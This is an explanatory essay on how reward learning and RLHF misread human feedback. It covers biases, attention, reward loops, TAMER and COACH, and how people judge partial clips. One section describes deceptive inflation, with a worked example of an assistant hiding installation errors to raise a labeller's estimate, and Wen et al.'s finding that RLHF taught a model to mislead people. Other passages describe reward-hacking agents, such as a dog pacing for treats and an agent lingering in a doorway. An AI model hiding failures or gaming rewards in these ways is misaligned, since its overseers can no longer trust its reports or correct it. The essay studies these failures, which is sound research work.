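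People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think an AI system could learn a good deal if someone gave it a few.

Examining how a person makes decisions might also help. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Someone who could read her decision procedure step by step, and knew what its internal symbols stood for,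 might be able to tell which. An introspective report seems to offer the same information with much less effort.

### Learning a person's errors from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well a system can learn people's biases from only a few assumptions. Their example is a graduate student who allows a month for a paper she expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes random errors can't tell whether she underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

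Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations or took detours to avoid them. Half of them also made random errors. A neural network had to learn each demonstrator's planner as well as the rewards. The researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar grids. They also assumed either that they knew the true rewards on some of the grids or that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They scored each method by how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

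| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with true rewards known on most grids | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

The result in the last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since nothing in that method favours a sensible explanation over a perverse one. Yet this method predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, while no other method predicted more than 64%. A system can therefore predict a person's actions well while learning almost nothing about what the person wants.

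Shah and colleagues concluded that their own approach lost more accuracy by using a neural network than it gained by learning the demonstrator's biases. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm collected 98% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Their full results seem more favorable to learning the biases than that comparison suggests. The exact algorithm collected less than 9% for two of the demonstrators that made random errors, and averaged 72% over all twelve. But none of the demonstrators was a person, and real people may plan differently from one task to the next.

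### When errors are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer can often learn more about what a person wants from irrational choices than from perfectly rational ones. In one of their simulations, a driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if it cared a great deal about speed, but not if it cared less. Watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

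Random error can be informative too. A perfect chooser picks the better of two replies every time, whether the reward gap is 1 or 2. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule picks it more often when the gap is larger, so anyone who knows her β can estimate the gap from how often she errs.

These benefits depend on the observer having the right model of the errors. In tests by Chan and colleagues, an observer that assumed the Boltzmann rule for people with other biases could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule. This is useful because nobody is likely to know exactly how short-sighted a given person is. But a real person has a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered.

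A person's errors may also shrink as she finds out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer knows only that her average loss from poor choices falls towards zero, it can do almost as well as she does by copying her latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better thrillers are for her than other genres, because she gives little evidence about the others once she has settled. The observer can learn more if it can assume more about how she errs. If she follows the Boltzmann rule, with estimates of her own enjoyment that get steadily more accurate, counting how often she chooses each genre is enough to recover the differences in reward.

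### Limited attention

A labeller may split her choices evenly between two replies because they are equally good. She may also do so because one is much better in a way that takes effort to notice, such as a correct notice period in the fourth paragraph. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first kind of comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as small reward gaps. Xing's alternative uses log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A and 2 means 88%:

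log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

Attention serves the same function as β but can differ from pair to pair. The default represents influences unrelated to quality, such as the order of the replies.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when a majority of labellers judges each pair correctly. Suppose reply A is best, B is second and C is worst. B and C are short letters that anyone can compare line by line, so 88% of labellers prefer B to C. A is a long letter whose merits are harder to see, so only 60% prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. The Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit these labels are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because its advantage over C is so easy to see.

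More labels would not correct this order. Xing proves that if the defaults can take any value, the same labels fit any set of rewards. Econometricians have run into a similar problem. When people may also start with mistaken beliefs, *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) recovers what they value only under strong extra conditions, or by assuming that their beliefs are not too far wrong.

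Uneven attention should be detectable in real data. If every reply has a single score, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C. In the example the leads are 0.4, 2.0 and 0.4 in log-odds, which breaks this rule. Xing checked 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the leads didn't fit any set of scores, while chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and it weakens when tied votes count as half a win for each side. Pooling different voters and questions could also produce it, so it is only weak evidence about attention.

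Response times might help to distinguish options that are nearly equal from options whose difference the labeller missed. In an older dataset that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. However, these people were judging angles, not expressing preferences. A labeller who misses an error, such as a wrong notice period, may still answer quickly and confidently.

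### What a person's own account adds

The obvious way to learn what the cake eater wants is to ask him. These experiments did not measure how much his answer would add, so we can only infer it from the results above.

Suppose an observer thinks the man is equally likely to want the cake or to be slipping. Both explanations predict cake every night, so watching him leaves the odds even, however many nights it goes on. He then says that he doesn't want the cake and that he keeps slipping. Suppose also that such reports are right 80% of the time, whichever explanation is true. Out of 100 men like him, 50 are slipping, and 40 of those say so. The other 50 want the cake, and 10 of those wrongly say that they are slipping. Of the 50 men who say they are slipping, 40 are, so the observer's belief that this man is slipping should rise from 50% to 80%.

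If reports are right only half the time, 25 men from each group say they are slipping, so the observer's belief should stay at 50%. This holds even if the man is sincere and sounds certain.

Errors may also be more common in one direction, which a single accuracy figure would hide. For example, men who want cake may be embarrassed to admit it. Suppose 50 of 100 men want the cake and 50 are slipping, and that 60% of the first group and 90% of the second say they are slipping. Of the 75 men who say "I slip", 45 are right, so hearing this raises the belief that a man is slipping from 50% to only 60%. Of the 25 who say "I want it", 20 are right, so hearing that raises the belief that he wants it from 50% to 80%.

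When the observer doesn't know how accurate the reports are, how much it should learn from a report depends on which accuracies it assumes are likely. If accuracies of 80% and 50% seem equally likely, the report raises the observer's belief in what was reported from 50% to 65%. If 80% and 20% seem equally likely, the report doesn't change the belief.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to what people say about themselves, because speaking is a kind of behavior. If a man eats cake and says he doesn't want it, he may have slipped and be describing himself correctly, or he may want cake, have chosen well, and be wrong about himself. Both explanations fit his eating and his words, so researchers have to assume or measure how accurate his reports are. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a person's own view of his rationality as an easy solution, because such views change with details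 as small as the order of the questions. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because, if real people had misreported their rewards, the researchers could not have found out.

Studies that compare stated weights with fitted weights test whether people know what drove their choices, and for rented homes the two sets of weights agreed well. These studies don't test whether people know what they want. The cake eater may know that seeing the cake makes him eat it, and still be unsure whether he wants to. To test what he says about his wants, a researcher would need some cases in which she already knows what he wants. Shah and colleagues' most successful method also needed such cases, and they could supply them because they had written the rewards themselves.

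## Mistaken ideas of how the agent learns and what it did, 2006 to 2025

A person can know exactly what she wants, and why, and still give feedback that teaches an agent something else. She may mean something by a reward that the agent's learning algorithm can't interpret, or she may be wrong about what the agent did because she saw only part of its work. The Boltzmann rule allows for her sometimes picking the worse option by chance, but not for either of these problems.

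### Rewards for what the agent should do next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen. Participants could use the mouse to send the robot a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, but they could not give it orders. They could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. The robot did not use these object clicks, but the researchers recorded them to find out what people meant.

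The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many participants used them to suggest what the robot should do next. Eight people attached fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object the robot had last used. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or an empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf in front of the robot. Such a reward makes sense as a hint to pick the object up, but not as praise for something the robot had done. The algorithm credited the reward to the robot's last action, such as turning to face the shelf.

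The experiment may have encouraged this, since participants had no other way to give advice and clicking on an object seems like a way to point to it. Many participants eventually noticed that clicking on objects made no difference, and stopped. They also gave rewards more often as training continued, and some said in interviews that they had realized their feedback was helping. People can therefore correct some of their mistaken ideas about an agent by watching it, but here the correction came late, because this algorithm benefits most from early rewards.

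On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when the robot was doing little right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage it, or that they gave up on negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them. When a reward is meant as encouragement, Q-learning still treats it as evidence that the last action was good.

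All but one of the participants still managed to teach the task. Thomaz and Breazeal published a journal article on the project, *Teachable robots*, in 2008. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the work, reports that an agent learned faster and better when the researchers designed it around these habits.

### A reward loop

Misread rewards can also stop an agent from ever finishing its task. Suppose a woman trains a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house. She gives +1 for each step towards the house, including the last step through the door, and −0.5 for each step back. These numbers are right as comments on single steps, but an agent that adds up its rewards gains 0.5 every time it steps back and then forward again, so it can earn more by pacing than by going in.

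Whether it does so depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Suppose the dog is one step from the door and the discount factor is 0.9. Going in earns 1 and ends the task. Pacing for ever earns

−0.5 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9³ × 1 − … = 2.1

so the dog never goes in. With these rewards, pacing is the better choice whenever the discount factor is above about 0.82. The trainer can break the loop by punishing each step back more heavily than she rewards each step forward, or by rewarding only the step through the door.

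*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used such loops to find out what people think they are doing when they reward an agent. Someone who thinks of rewards as incentives should avoid loops, or remove them once the agent exploits them, but someone who uses rewards to say "right" and "wrong" has no reason to worry about them.

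In their first experiment, 39 people watched 24 virtual dogs each take one step on a nine-tile grid, which had a path to a house and a garden to avoid. After each step, they used a slider to give feedback ranging from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures, such as two scoldings and two praises, to nothing. Based partly on these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog could walk for a net reward. Sixteen people rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, while 15 rewarded only the correct steps.

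Each dog took only one step, so nobody saw a loop. Ho and colleagues therefore had 37 other people train a single dog that improved over several days regardless of their feedback. On the eighth day the dog walked a six-step loop through the garden, and feedback for the whole loop still totalled +0.67 on average, where the highest reward for one step was +1. When another group first saw seven days of perfect behaviour, the average was only +0.19, not reliably different from zero. People give less praise as an agent improves, which lowers the total reward for a loop, but they still rewarded the correct steps along the path.

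The most direct test used dogs that really learned. Each of 180 people trained a dog for 10 game days, with a bonus that depended on how well it later performed alone. Some dogs had an algorithm that treated each reward as a sign of whether the action was correct, and others tried to collect as much reward as possible. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the first kind reliably learned to go into the house. The others paced along the path collecting treats. These reward collectors could learn the task from simulated trainers who rewarded entering the house highly and punished steps backwards or into the garden. But participants did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps when a dog exploited them. The results were similar with dogs that never acted at random, and with learners that looked like children.

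Ten game days may be too few for people to work out what is going wrong. Participants in the kitchen experiment did adjust to their robot, but they only had to notice that a click did nothing. People training the dog would have had to realise that it was responding to their praise in a way they had never intended. People may also have good reason to expect a learner to grasp what they mean, since children often do. A later study, *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment that carries a message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that leaves the offender worse off.

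Ho and colleagues point out that the two ways of using rewards can't be told apart when the learner makes just one choice. A labeller who gives a chatbot's whole reply a single score therefore can't create a loop within that reply. The danger is greater for an agent that takes many steps and receives feedback on each.

### Predicting the trainer

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had already proposed a method that avoids the simplest loops. The agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes whichever action it expects her to reward most, without considering later rewards. UT Austin explains that this in effect sets the discount factor to 0. On the path to the house, a TAMER agent predicts +1 for stepping forward and −0.5 for stepping back, so it steps forward until it is inside.

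In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone argue that the agent can ignore later rewards because an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before she judges it. Her feedback therefore works as a label on that action, but the agent still has to work out which action she meant. When actions follow each other quickly, TAMER spreads the credit over recent ones, assuming that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds.

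Nine people, at least a quarter of whom could not program, trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Learning methods that work without a trainer had hardly begun to improve by their third game. The best of these methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games to do so.

TAMER corrects one mismatch between what trainers mean and what the algorithm assumes, but it makes assumptions of its own. If a trainer rewards any step onto the path, as 16 people did in the later dog experiment, TAMER rates stepping back as highly as stepping forward. TAMER also learns nothing from silence, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) observed that some trainers use silence as a signal, and designed algorithms that take the trainer's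 strategy into account. Because TAMER ignores later rewards, the trainer also has more work to do, judging every step by its consequences. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) considered far-sighted algorithms easier on trainers when they work, but harder to design and still worse at many complex tasks.

### The same step, praised or scolded

TAMER also works best if the trainer gives the same action the same feedback each time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people do this. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile by the shortest route that avoided green tiles. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and programmed it to behave accordingly in the first two rounds. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour, and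 a good dog took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour.

| The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the first step of the third (−50 to 50) |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three cases, but people tended to praise it when it was an improvement and scold it otherwise. Responses varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points, and only the group with the bad dog differed significantly from the others.

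MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows an action's advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in that situation. Suppose the bad route is worth 0 to the trainer, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that usually takes the bad route, −4 for one that usually takes the best route, and 0 for one that always takes the detour.

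The last of these predictions fits the data poorly. People who had watched the alright dog repeat the same detour scolded it instead of giving neutral feedback, and on average they were at least as harsh as people who had watched a good dog get worse. Perhaps they expected some progress after two rounds of training. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on what the agent did before, but weaker evidence that it does so in precisely this way.

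An agent that takes such feedback as a fixed score can unlearn correct behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this by using TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many quick rewards for staying, which the algorithm added together. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still, they gave it a single reward, and it drove off. For example, if the algorithm had estimated the value of staying at 10 and of moving at 5, a reward of 1 would pull the estimate for staying below the estimate for moving. The trainer meant to confirm that staying was still right, but the algorithm lowered its estimate of what staying was worth.

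Their alternative, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise makes the action more likely and any scolding makes it less likely. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked and planned the feedback accordingly. The test shows that COACH can learn from a skilled trainer, but it doesn't show whether COACH also works with people who misunderstand how it learns.

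### Judging what nobody saw

All of these trainers could watch everything the agent did, but people who rate an AI assistant's work often can't. A chatbot may consult web pages the user never opens or run commands whose output she doesn't read, and she may still give its answer a thumbs-up that the developer uses for training. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such judgements.

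In their model, the labeller sees some evidence of what happened, judges how likely each possible course of events is, and works out the average value, weighted by those likelihoods. She then chooses between two pieces of work by the Boltzmann rule, using these estimates instead of the true values. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it learns her estimates and trains the agent to maximize them.

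One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 to the labeller, and an untouched system 0. A failure is worth −2 if she sees the error, because she can repair the damage at once, and −4 if she discovers it later. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 75% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 25% chance that it hid a failure, so her estimate is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −1. This is better than the −2 for a visible error, so she prefers the empty log 73% of the time when shown both.

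If half of all attempts succeed, and she always recognises a success, the assistant's policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True average value | Labeller's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | 0 | −1 |
| Try, and show any error | 1 | 1 |
| Try, and hide any error | 0 | 1.5 |

Training will favour hiding errors from the labeller, although showing them is better for her. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's work looks good partly because the labeller overestimates it more than she would overestimate the best policy's work. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

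They call the other failure overjustification, in which the agent makes good work less valuable overall in order to convince the labeller that it is good. Suppose another assistant's installations always succeed but leave only a short log, and the labeller thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure. A success is worth 4 and a hidden failure −4, so she estimates the value at 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2. A long log would convince her that the installation had worked, but the effort of reading it would reduce the value to 3. Training will favour the long log because it raises her estimate from 2 to 3, even though it lowers the true value from 4 to 3. Everything in the log is true, but she would have been better off trusting the assistant without it.

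Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same evidence, an agent that maximises the labeller's estimates either follows a truly best policy or shows at least one of these failures. The reason is simple arithmetic, since

labeller's estimate = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If a labeller rates a policy at least as highly as the best one when it is actually worse, the labeller must be overestimating it more, or underestimating it less, than the best one.

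A labeller can evaluate a policy correctly despite missing evidence if she knows how the agent behaves. If she knew that the first assistant always tried and always hid its errors, she would read an empty log as a failure worth −4. Her average estimate of that policy would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0, which is correct. Lang and colleagues show that this always holds for a labeller who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, even if she sees nothing. They call the case unrealistic, and training makes it more so, because the policy keeps changing while she forms her idea of it.

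### Answers that persuade without being right

A labeller can also miss things she is shown, if checking them takes more time or skill than she has. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a language model had answered a question about a long text correctly or written a correct computer program. RLHF made the model better at convincing people that its work was correct, but not at doing the tasks correctly. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points, and the share of wrong programs rose by 18. Lang and colleagues cite this as evidence of something close to deceptive inflation.

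Wen and colleagues also trained the model on correctness itself, rewarding it only when it chose the right answer or its program passed every test. Its answers became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the model wasn't rewarded for explaining its answers well, and people often marked its answers as "unsure".

Wen and colleagues say the model learned to exploit people's weaknesses because the reward used in ordinary training was imperfect. The comparison supports this, but it also shows that approval can understate progress, because people failed to recognise some of the improvement. Rewarding the model for clearer explanations might help them recognise it, but only if labellers can tell an explanation that helps them check an answer from one that merely makes it sound right.

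### Working back from a mistaken belief

If a developer knew what the labeller believed, the system could try to correct for it. In the installation example, ordinary RLHF gives an untouched system and a hidden failure the same score of −1, because they leave the same empty log. A system that knows about her 75% and 25% can treat the score as a mixture:

0.75 × (value of an untouched system) + 0.25 × (value of a hidden failure) = −1

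This doesn't settle the two values, because 0 and −4 fit, and so do −1 and −1. If the labeller also judges a case where she can see that the assistant changed nothing, and that case turns out to be worth 0, a hidden failure must be worth −4. The system can then learn that hiding errors is a bad policy. Lang and colleagues prove that the labeller's choices sometimes determine all the values that matter, but that in other realistic cases no amount of feedback is enough. In small experiments, accounting for what the labeller could see improved the agent's performance.

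The correction can fail if the system is wrong about her belief. Suppose it assumes that she thinks the two explanations of an empty log are equally likely. It will then conclude that a hidden failure is worth only −2, the same as one she can see, and that the assistant has no reason to show its errors.

The system can't learn a labeller's beliefs from the same choices it uses to learn her preferences, because a low score for an empty log may mean that she suspects a failure or that she dislikes having nothing installed. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raises the same difficulty for biases. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore make a preliminary proposal to adapt a large AI model so that its internal representations mimic what labellers believe about an agent's behaviour, and to use those representations to interpret their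 feedback. They also argue that the system may not need an exact model of the labeller's beliefs if its model is flexible enough to include the true one.

More simply, a developer could ask the labeller, after she has judged an empty log, whether she thinks the assistant tried to install anything. Because the question is about what the assistant did, she can answer it accurately without knowing the reasons for her choice. A single answer wouldn't give the exact probabilities that the calculation needs, but it could show that she had imagined something that never happened.

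## Mistaken ideas of what the agent will do next, 2017 to 2026

A labeller who sees everything an agent did may still judge it partly on what she expects it to do next. This is hard to avoid when she compares short clips, because most end before the agent finishes its task. If a clip ends with a robot reaching for a full cup, she may like it because she pictures the robot carrying the cup to the table, or dislike it because she pictures a spill. Her label records which clip she preferred but not what she pictured.

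*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, so its method doesn't account for what they expect the agent to do next. Its own results suggested that these expectations do affect people's choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the reward functions it learned gave credit for rewards the agent had yet to earn.

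### Four ways to score a clip

The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. It depends on the agent's policy, since a skilled driver can expect more from a difficult junction than a beginner can. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action first and then follows its policy. An action's advantage is its value minus the situation's value. Under the best possible policy, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage. Researchers write V for the value of a situation and Q for the value of an action, and add an asterisk (V\*, Q\*) when they assume the best possible policy.

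In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) used a delivery game that makes these quantities easy to calculate. A vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. Suppose the vehicle is six moves from its destination. In clip A it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin. In clip B it drives three moves towards the destination.

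These clips get different scores under four models of what people judge. Each model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the gap between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

| Model | Score of a clip | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | sum of r | −2 | −3 |
| Regret | sum of (Q\* − V\*) | −5 | 0 |
| Reward plus expected future | sum of r, plus V of the last situation | 39 | 44 |
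| Belief-based | sum of (Qb − Vb) | −5 | 0 |

If people judge by the sum of the rewards for each step, they prefer clip A 73% of the time, because of the coin. The regret model, which Brad Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022, compares each action with the best one available. From the start, perfect play would earn 44 points. After clip A the vehicle is nine moves away and can finish with at most 39, so clip A loses 5 points. Clip B loses none, and people who judge by regret prefer it 99% of the time.

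The last two models use the labeller's expectations. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, V is what she believes the future is worth, whether or not she is right. In the belief-based model from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar and colleagues, 2025), she judges actions by what they are worth to the agent she thinks she is training, and b is the policy she believes it has. The table assumes that she correctly expects perfect play after each clip, in which case the last three models agree that B is 5 points better. They disagree when she expects something else. If she wrongly believes that clip A ends two moves from the destination, she expects another 48 points, scores A at 46, and prefers it 88% of the time.

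When luck plays a part, regret also differs from scores that count the actual outcome, such as summed reward or reward plus expected future. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore separate regret, which judges the decision, from the change in expected return, which judges how things turned out:

change in expected return = sum of r + V\* of the last situation − V\* of the first

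In a game without chance, such as the basic delivery game, this is the same as the regret score.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the 2022 work found regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and produced reward functions closer to the true one. The evidence comes from games whose point system people had learned, so they could work out what a good move was. Whether regret or summed reward better fits the choices of someone comparing two clips of a robot folding laundry is less clear.

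### A means that looks like an end

An algorithm built on the wrong model of how people judge can learn the wrong goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyzed the case where people judge the expected future but the algorithm is built as if they were adding up rewards. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns a reward function that equals the value function, give or take a constant.

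An agent trained on that function can get stuck. A version of their example has a waiting room, a doorway and a prize room. At each step in the waiting room, the agent has a one-in-fifteen chance of getting into the doorway. A step in the doorway gives a reward of -1, and a step in the prize room gives a reward of 20 and sends the agent back to the waiting room. The best policy is to go through the doorway each time. A round then takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step.

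The expected future reward from the doorway is 16.8 higher than from the waiting room, because an agent in the doorway has already finished the long wait. From the prize room it is 18.9 higher. An algorithm that wrongly treats these values as rewards will calculate that an agent earns 16.8 for each step it stays in the doorway, but only about 2.1 per step if it keeps going round. The trained agent therefore stays in the doorway forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst result possible.

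Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, mixing even a little value into reward is enough to cause trouble if the prize is large and the wait is long. They expect the same wherever the agent can reach the real goal only rarely but can linger at a stepping stone. Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

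They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist an urge for a minute, then for longer. An AI therapist that had learned to value each short success might keep asking for one more minute, since a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. The developer would presumably notice and fix this, but the system might then learn to value some other intermediate step.

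The dog that paced along the path for treats failed in the same way, though here people only said which of two clips they preferred and did not praise individual steps. The danger is smaller if people judge by regret, because an algorithm that mistakes the advantage under perfect play for reward still learns an optimal policy. No action earns more than 0, and only the best actions earn 0. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly when the learned function only approximated the advantage, and any function learned from real labels will only approximate it.

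### Separating goals from expectations

Marklund and Van Roy wanted a method that recovers what a person wants even if her expectations are wrong. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach a treasure and loses one point for each step. A person compares a clip of one step to the left with a clip of two steps to the right, towards the treasure. If she thinks the left edge is a dead end, she prefers the second clip. If she thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, as in some old video games, she prefers the first.

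Under the summed-reward model, both people should prefer the first clip, since its penalty is 1 instead of 2. The regret model does no better if the second person is wrong about the edge. If an algorithm correctly models the robot as unable to pass through the edge, and assumes she knows this too, it will attribute her preference for the left side to something rewarding there. An algorithm that fits reward plus expected future reward can instead attribute her preference to her expecting good things to follow.

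The algorithm can tell these explanations apart by using pairs of clips that end in the same place. The person expects the same thing to happen after both clips, so only the rewards inside the clips can explain her preference. Once the algorithm has learned the rewards, it can use clips with different endings to infer what she expects from each ending.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two main assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes what the person wants over the long run. The second is that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue, with one fixed idea of how the agent behaves and how the world works. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and a set of expectations together reproduce all her preferences between clips, the reward function is the right one. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Marklund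 and Van Roy assume how people combine wants and expectations into a choice.

They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side, and so rated all the corners highly. The algorithm recovered the same goal from both. When the two clips in each pair ended in different places, it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 per square, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It needed more when expectations influenced the choices more, and fewer when the clips ended in the same place.

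The method is also fairly safe to use when nobody knows how people judge. If they only add up rewards, the algorithm can still find the right reward function by setting all the expectations to zero. An algorithm that assumes people only add up rewards, however, generally fails on people who think ahead. If people judge by regret, the method works only when they understand the environment correctly.

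The simulated people followed the model exactly, though, and never changed their expectations. Real labellers watch the agent improve, so what they expect it to do in the rest of a clip probably changes with what they have already seen. In the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people praised or scolded the same step depending on how the dog had behaved earlier. A single set of expectations would then not fit all the labels one person gives.

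### Working out what people believe about the world

Some earlier researchers tried to estimate people's mistaken beliefs directly. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, started from the observation that a clumsy action may be nearly the best one given what the person expects it to do. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so someone steering a spacecraft may brake too late while aiming at the right spot.

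Their algorithm takes a person's actions on tasks whose goals are known, and searches for the beliefs about the controls that would make those actions sensible. It needs several tasks or some other restriction, because any actions on a single task could be explained by a belief that every button leads straight to the target. Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's true physics did. Reddy and colleagues could then help the players by working out where each was trying to go and steering the craft there.

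That approach requires tasks with known goals. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to infer goals and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot. In their example, a vacuum cleaner can't grip hardwood floors, and an owner who doesn't realize this may give it a low rating for avoiding the living room, where it would have got stuck. In a simulated grid where the rater confused the robot's "up" and "down" commands, their method's reward estimates were off by 12.2 on their measure of distance, compared with 26.7 when they assumed that the rater understood the commands.

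Gong and Zhang also asked people to rate a robot that fetched coffee in simulated sun or rain. It could carry an umbrella, but might then spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one, with 12 usable responses for each. In the simulation the humanoid was less likely to spill, but participants expected the opposite, rating the risk at 3.58 out of 5 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot (p = 0.047). Participants also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The preferences inferred by Gong and Zhang's method matched these statements, while a version that ignored mistaken beliefs inferred that people cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

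This is a striking reversal, but the groups were very small. The researchers' only measure of what people wanted was their answer to one question, "How much do you care about the robot being wet?" If those answers were wrong, the method that agreed with them was wrong too.

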